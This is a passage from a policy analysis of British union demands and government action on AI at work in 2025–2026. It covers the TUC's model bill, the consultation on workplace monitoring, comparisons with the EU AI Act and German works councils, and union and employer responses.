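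Only the model bill is drafted as law. The board seats and the capital gains change are specific enough for officials to draft and cost, but the strategy doesn't estimate the cost of either. It sets no rate or threshold for the wealth taxes, no level for the improved benefits, and no test in the research funding proposal for whether a technology replaces workers or helps them. The insurance firm's 40 handlers would gain most from the benefits and retraining, but the TUC has not yet said how much they would get or who would pay.

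### Cost, overlap and bargaining coverage

Employers can object that this consultation would delay useful software. The ICO's *Monitoring workers guidance summary of responses* records one respondent's argument that the burden of consulting workers might prevent monitoring altogether. The objection is weak for the warehouse, because a month is short compared with the time it takes to buy and install such a system, and the employer would probably be writing an impact assessment anyway.

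The objection is much stronger for a café with 15 staff and an AI rota app. Working hours are on the high-risk list and the café is too big for the small-business exemption, so the owner would have to assess the app, consult about it every year and keep a register. Frequent software updates add to the problem, because Allen and Masters leave ministers to explain in guidance how assessments should deal with changes to a system. They also allow ministers to issue guidance on when a routine decision is not high-risk, but a simple exemption for low-stakes rota tools would answer the objection better.

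A second complaint is that data protection and equality law already cover much of this. The impact assessments do overlap, and a sensible statute would let an employer write one document for both purposes. But people's rights against automated decisions apply only when software decides alone, and Parliament has recently loosened the rules. The legal charity Public Law Project warned MPs that the 2025 changes would remove people's general right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The right would remain only for decisions that used especially sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

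A right of challenge helps only people who know they have it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Applicants could at least learn from the bill's register that an automated system existed.

The TUC's most serious difficulty is that few private-sector workers have a union to bargain for them. The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) reports that collective agreements helped set pay for 39.9 per cent of British jobs in 2025. The figure was 89.6 per cent in the public sector, 19.5 per cent in the private sector, and about 10 per cent at employers with fewer than 50 staff.

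Even the private-sector figure may overstate union bargaining, because it comes from a survey of employers whose question also covers agreements made by workers' committees. When the government asked employees, 13.3 per cent of those in the private sector said a union agreement affected their pay and conditions, though some may not know how their employer sets their pay. Neither survey counts agreements about AI, which are presumably rarer.

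Allen and Masters partly avoid the problem by giving rights to individuals and allowing elected representatives to stand in for a union. But those representatives would have no support from union officials and no easy way to organise a strike. If nobody stood for election, the employer would only have to send staff the information. The rights that would cover most private-sector workers therefore leave the final decision with the employer, and the bargaining that could change that decision would at first cover only a minority. Sectoral bargaining is the TUC's best answer, but the TUC has not published a design for it outside social care.

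### The EU and Germany

The law firm CMS's *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable* points out that the bill follows the EU's AI Act in regulating by risk, but in a simpler form. The Act also treats AI used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and some allocation of work as high-risk. It puts most duties on the companies that supply the systems, whereas the TUC puts them on employers. Under the Act, employers must assign competent people to oversee such a system and must tell workers and their representatives before using it, but they do not have to negotiate.

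The EU is stricter on emotion recognition, which it has banned at work since February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons. The duties on employers were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

German works councils have more power than staff would get under either the EU Act or the TUC's bill. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology capable of monitoring workers' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. A German warehouse therefore could not switch on the scoring software just because a month had passed.

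The council has less control over the decision to replace staff. It cannot veto the loss of 40 jobs, but if the cuts are large enough relative to the size of the workplace, it can insist on a "social plan" that compensates the people who lose their jobs. The model bill contains nothing similar. But German employees have these rights only where they have elected a council, and many workplaces have never had one.

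## What Labour governments have adopted and refused

By December 2026 Parliament had not passed the TUC's model bill or any other law specifically about AI at work. Labour ministers had given unions stronger rights to organise, dropped a plan on copyright, consulted on monitoring software and invited union officials onto several advisory bodies.

### The missing AI Bill and the Employment Rights Act

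The TUC told its unions in the summer of 2026 that Labour's promised AI Bill "has not materialised". At a House of Commons meeting for freelance journalists on 8 June, the Labour MP John McDonnell said, "We're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments," according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026). He wanted the journalists' union to discuss how to refine the TUC's proposals. The bill would have dealt with the developers of the most powerful models, so call-centre staff lost little directly. But depending on its scope, it might have given backbenchers a chance to add clauses on employment.

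The Employment Rights Act, which became law in December 2025, makes it easier for unions to enter workplaces and win recognition. It does not carry out the pledge on workplace surveillance, which *Workplace surveillance technologies*, a guide for employers by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists as "Not part of the ERA".

Since October 2026 a union has had a right to seek access to the warehouse with 400 staff, and the government accepted the TUC's request that weekly visits be a model term. Employers with fewer than 21 workers are mostly exempt. An employer who blocks access can be fined up to £500,000 for the most serious breaches. Every employer must also tell staff that they have a right to join a union. If recognition goes to a ballot, the union now needs only a simple majority of those who vote, so it could win by 80 votes to 70. The old rules also required at least 40 per cent of the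 whole group to vote yes, which meant 160 people in this warehouse.

The union would still have no right to bargain over the disciplinary scores, because ministers have not added technology to the subjects that statutory recognition covers. The software's shift-setting might come up in talks about hours. For everything else, the union would depend on the employer's goodwill or its members' willingness to strike.

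### Automated decisions and copyright

Parliament moved away from the TUC's position on automated decisions. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an employer could leave a significant decision entirely to software only if a contract made this necessary, another law authorised it or the person gave explicit consent. Now most employers can do so as long as they provide safeguards, such as a human review for anyone who asks. However, *Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation paper on workplace monitoring, accepts that these rules still apply when a manager gives the software's decision only token approval.

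The government gave way on copyright. In December 2024 it proposed letting developers train AI models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. By summer 2026, the TUC reported, it no longer intended to weaken copyright protection. Existing law therefore still applies, but it does not guarantee that creative workers are paid when developers train models on their work. In September, Naomi Pohl of the Musicians' Union was still asking for licensing with "fair pay for creators and performers" (Jarvis, 2026, *How trade unions have responded to Andy Burnham’s conference speech*).

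### The monitoring consultation

Ministers have become less definite about the surveillance pledge. In September 2025 Lord Leong, answering for the business department, said the government had committed to making monitoring technology "subject to consultation and negotiation" (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2025). On 8 July 2026, twelve days before Starmer left office, ministers opened a consultation on whether they needed to intervene at all. They wrote that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence showed no clear problem.

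The proposals would apply in England, Wales and Scotland. They cover digital tools, with or without AI, that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions based on it. These would include a haulier's cab cameras, keystroke logging, fingerprint entry and the warehouse's scores. The proposals probably would not cover the supermarket's shift software, because it uses no information about the staff, though the TUC's model bill would. They also would not cover AI agents that process insurance claims, unless the agents monitored workers.

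Ministers set out three options and said they had no settled preference.

Option A is a statutory code of practice. It would give workers no new claim, but a tribunal could consider it in claims they can already bring. Suppose the warehouse introduced its scores without telling anyone, then sacked the picker because of them. If she won £8,000 for unfair dismissal and the tribunal found the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could add up to £2,000. Colleagues who kept their jobs would get nothing. Many couriers and drivers are legally "workers" rather than employees and cannot claim unfair dismissal, so the code would do least for some of the people whom software manages most closely. Ministers listed this among the code's limitations.

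Option B, a legal duty to consult and negotiate, is the only option that would carry out the 2024 pledge. But ministers described a lighter version that would require only consultation, with the employer providing information, letting staff comment and recording how it had considered their views. The stronger version would set minimum periods and require negotiation "with a view to agreement", though the employer could go ahead without an agreement. Workers would enforce the duty through tribunals, and ministers suggested compensation for a failure to consult rather than a ban on the technology.

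Option C is guidance with no legal force. Ministers conceded that it might have little effect on the employers least interested in good practice.

The questionnaire included options that went further than the proposals. Respondents could say that in specified high-risk cases an employer "should not proceed without agreement", a rule that would give British staff something close to a German works council's power over monitoring. They could also support requiring an employer to suspend a system until it had consulted properly. Ministers did not recommend either idea, but asking about them allows officials to count the support.

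The main practical objection to a legal duty to consult is that software changes all the time. A redundancy has an obvious starting point, but employers often introduce monitoring through pilots and updates, and managers and union reps could not hold talks about every new version. Ministers partly answered this objection by suggesting that a significant change in a system's purpose, or in how the employer uses its results, could trigger the duty. A warehouse could then fix a bug in its scheduling tool without consultation, but it would have to consult before using the tool for discipline.

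Evidence on the extent of workplace monitoring is poor. The UK government cited a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, up from one in five in ICO research two years earlier, but admitted that estimates range from 20 to 85 per cent. This uncertainty justifies collecting better figures but is a weak reason to do nothing, because the pledge concerns what happens when an employer introduces monitoring, however many do.

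### How unions and employers' lawyers replied

Adam Cantwell-Corn, whose 2025 strategy set out the TUC's wider demands, wrote its reply of 28 September with his colleague Isabella Rhodes. *Make Work Pay* welcomed the consultation and quoted the original pledge more fully than ministers had. The ministers' foreword left out the pledge's opening words, "At a minimum", and its statement that the new rules would not override existing collective agreements on surveillance.

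Cantwell-Corn and Rhodes argued that employers introduce monitoring without the negotiation it needs. They said this harms workers' dignity and makes the technology less effective, because staff distrust it and managers don't draw on staff expertise. They cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70 per cent had "no confidence" in how their employer involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is six years old and covers only one union, so it cannot show what British workers in general think now. But many of Prospect's members are engineers and scientists, who are unlikely to object to technology as such.

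The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which represents postal and telecoms staff, put more weight on the cost to employers. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) summarises the union's argument that monitoring increases stress and sickness absence and makes staff more likely to leave. Ministers had already accepted much of this, writing that excessive monitoring is linked to lower motivation and higher staff turnover. Whether employers will correct the problem without a legal duty remains in dispute.

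Employers' lawyers disagreed about what to expect. Osborne Clarke told clients that the outcome would probably include a duty to consult unions or worker representatives meaningfully. Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026) asked in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces* whether the proposals would provide clarity or simply add complexity for businesses. The government also wants to cut the regulatory burden on business by 25 per cent, which worried the TUC when officials began reviewing health and safety rules. A new duty on employers who buy monitoring software would be hard to reconcile with that target.

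### Ministers' case for speed, and the advisory bodies

Ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country because, they say, adoption offers the biggest gains for growth. They warned in the consultation that lengthy negotiations could deter useful technology and make firms less competitive. In the UK government's *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026), given that June, Starmer rejected both ignoring AI and removing all guardrails, and offered a "third path" that would back British technology firms without forgetting "who that progress must serve".

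Ministers also argue that involving workers helps adoption, since people who understand a system are more likely to accept it. Nowak agrees, but he and ministers differ over what happens when staff understand a system and still don't want it. If the purpose of involvement is faster adoption, the refusal is an obstacle, whereas Nowak's argument from fairness obliges him to take it seriously.

The new advisory bodies let unions give their views but not decide policy. In January 2026, Liz Kendall, Starmer's technology secretary, announced an AI and Future of Work Unit to study AI's effects on jobs. The unit sits inside government and advises ministers, who can ignore what unions tell it. The TUC also says that unions are "participating" in a new AI and Economics Institute. This may give them some influence over the evidence ministers see, but it does not give them a vote on policy.

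Unions have a stronger position in the AI Early Careers Alliance, a partnership of government, industry and unions that Mike Clancy of Prospect co-chairs. Morning Star's *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say* reported that the alliance would study how entry-level work is changing and help businesses redesign junior roles while keeping them open to young people. Ordinary workplace bargaining tends to miss these young people. As co-chair, Clancy can influence what the alliance studies and recommends, but he cannot make firms hire trainees.

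The £20 million package that came with the alliance includes AI bootcamps in England for young people at risk of unemployment. The TUC says 957,000 people under 24 are not in education, employment or training. The whole package would come to about £21 for each of them. A small programme may still teach ministers what works, but it will not do much by itself to reduce youth unemployment.

The TUC called the announcements "tentative first steps" towards a pro-worker AI agenda. Kate Bell, rather than Nowak, gave the fuller response. She called the measures on skills and early careers "a good start", then asked for legal rights over how employers introduce AI, workers on company boards and a fair share of the gains.

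Those larger demands have made little progress. The government has done most on public contracts, though mainly because unions campaigned against outsourcing in general. Departments must now apply a public interest test to contracts worth more than £1 million, and those with over £100 million a year in contracts must plan how to rebuild their own capacity. These rules could lead a department to build software instead of buying it, but they apply to cleaning as much as to AI. The TUC was still asking ministers to revive the Union Learning Fund, which used to pay for training through unions, and to raise taxes on wealth and banks.

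### Bargaining without a new law

Some unions have acted without waiting for ministers. Equity held an indicative ballot asking its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win better protection from AI. Almost all who voted said yes, which showed producers how members felt but did not authorise industrial action. Equity would need a formal ballot for that.

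Equity also wanted legislation. At the end of September 2026 its general secretary, Paul W Fleming, urged Burnham to introduce "personality rights", which would protect people's control over the use of their voice and likeness, Jarvis reported. An agreement with producers can protect an actor on their productions, but to stop a stranger from cloning her voice she would need rights against people who never employed her.

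The finance union Aegis has started with employers that already recognise it. Its *AI Starts with Workers* describes surveying members in July and August 2026, then spending the rest of the year asking those employers to discuss AI with the union. Aegis says it is "not opposed to innovation" and plans to campaign for legislation at the same time. Starting with these employers is probably the quickest way for a recognised union to make progress, but most private-sector workers have no such union.

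### Where unions agree and differ

The TUC's Congress in September 2026 unanimously passed Composite 13, a motion on AI whose title called for "a just transition through worker voice". A composite combines motions from several unions into a text they can all support, so a unanimous vote may hide differences between the unions. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026) presents Composite 13 as the CWU's motion and says the union also moved the only motion on AI at Labour's conference.

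At that conference the CWU and its technology branch, UTAW, launched an inquiry into AI that draws on the experience of members who build, manage and evaluate it. In it they warn of work "made worse in every way by AI" and propose measures that go beyond the composite. Bell, by contrast, says that most working people are not anti-AI, and Clancy is helping the government to plan for the change. All three want stronger rights for workers, but a union that thinks AI will improve many jobs can accept a deal on training and redesigned roles much more easily than one that expects AI to make work worse.

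PCS, the largest civil service union, is in a different position because the government that makes AI policy also employs most of its members and decides which of their tasks to automate. Ministers could therefore give PCS an agreement on AI without passing a law, by treating their own staff as they want other employers to treat theirs.

### The Burnham government

Burnham's first moves suggested he might do more about jobs. He gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place at cabinet meetings. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026) reported that Narayan rejected "tech boosterism" and promised regulation and other measures to deal with "material risks" to jobs and national security. Narayan had also signed the foreword to the monitoring consultation, so he already knew the form a legal duty to negotiate might take.

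Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, spoke to the TUC's Congress on 15 September in place of Burnham, whose father had just died. Haigh (2026), in *First Secretary of State Louise Haigh's speech to the Trade Union Congress*, said that people were "rightly" worried about what AI meant for their jobs. She discussed guardrails in terms of national security, society and working with international partners, but did not connect the worry about jobs to any new right at work.

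On 14 October ministers opened another consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026), on reforming employment status and protecting the self-employed. Though not an AI policy, it could matter a great deal to couriers who get their work from an app. If the law classed more of them as employees, they could claim unfair dismissal when an algorithm removed them from the app, and a code on monitoring would help them more.

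By the end of November Burnham was concentrating on frontier safety. On the 30th he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that people must keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plans to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on safety. The Budget had provided another £500 million, 25 times the early careers package, for testing frontier models and for cyber defences, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

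He announced no binding rules for AI developers, although Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation. Instead, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them help from the government's AI Security Institute. The only bill in the announcement was about cyber security. He said AI could help to "create good jobs", but he did not mention unions or consultation at work.

Nowak could make the same complaint about Burnham's priorities that he made about Sunak's. Burnham has a better excuse, since models are far more capable than they were in 2023 and he suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Still, a duty to negotiate over monitoring software doesn't depend on a G20 agreement, and the consultation on it had closed two months earlier. On 3 December, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still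 described the government as considering what to do.
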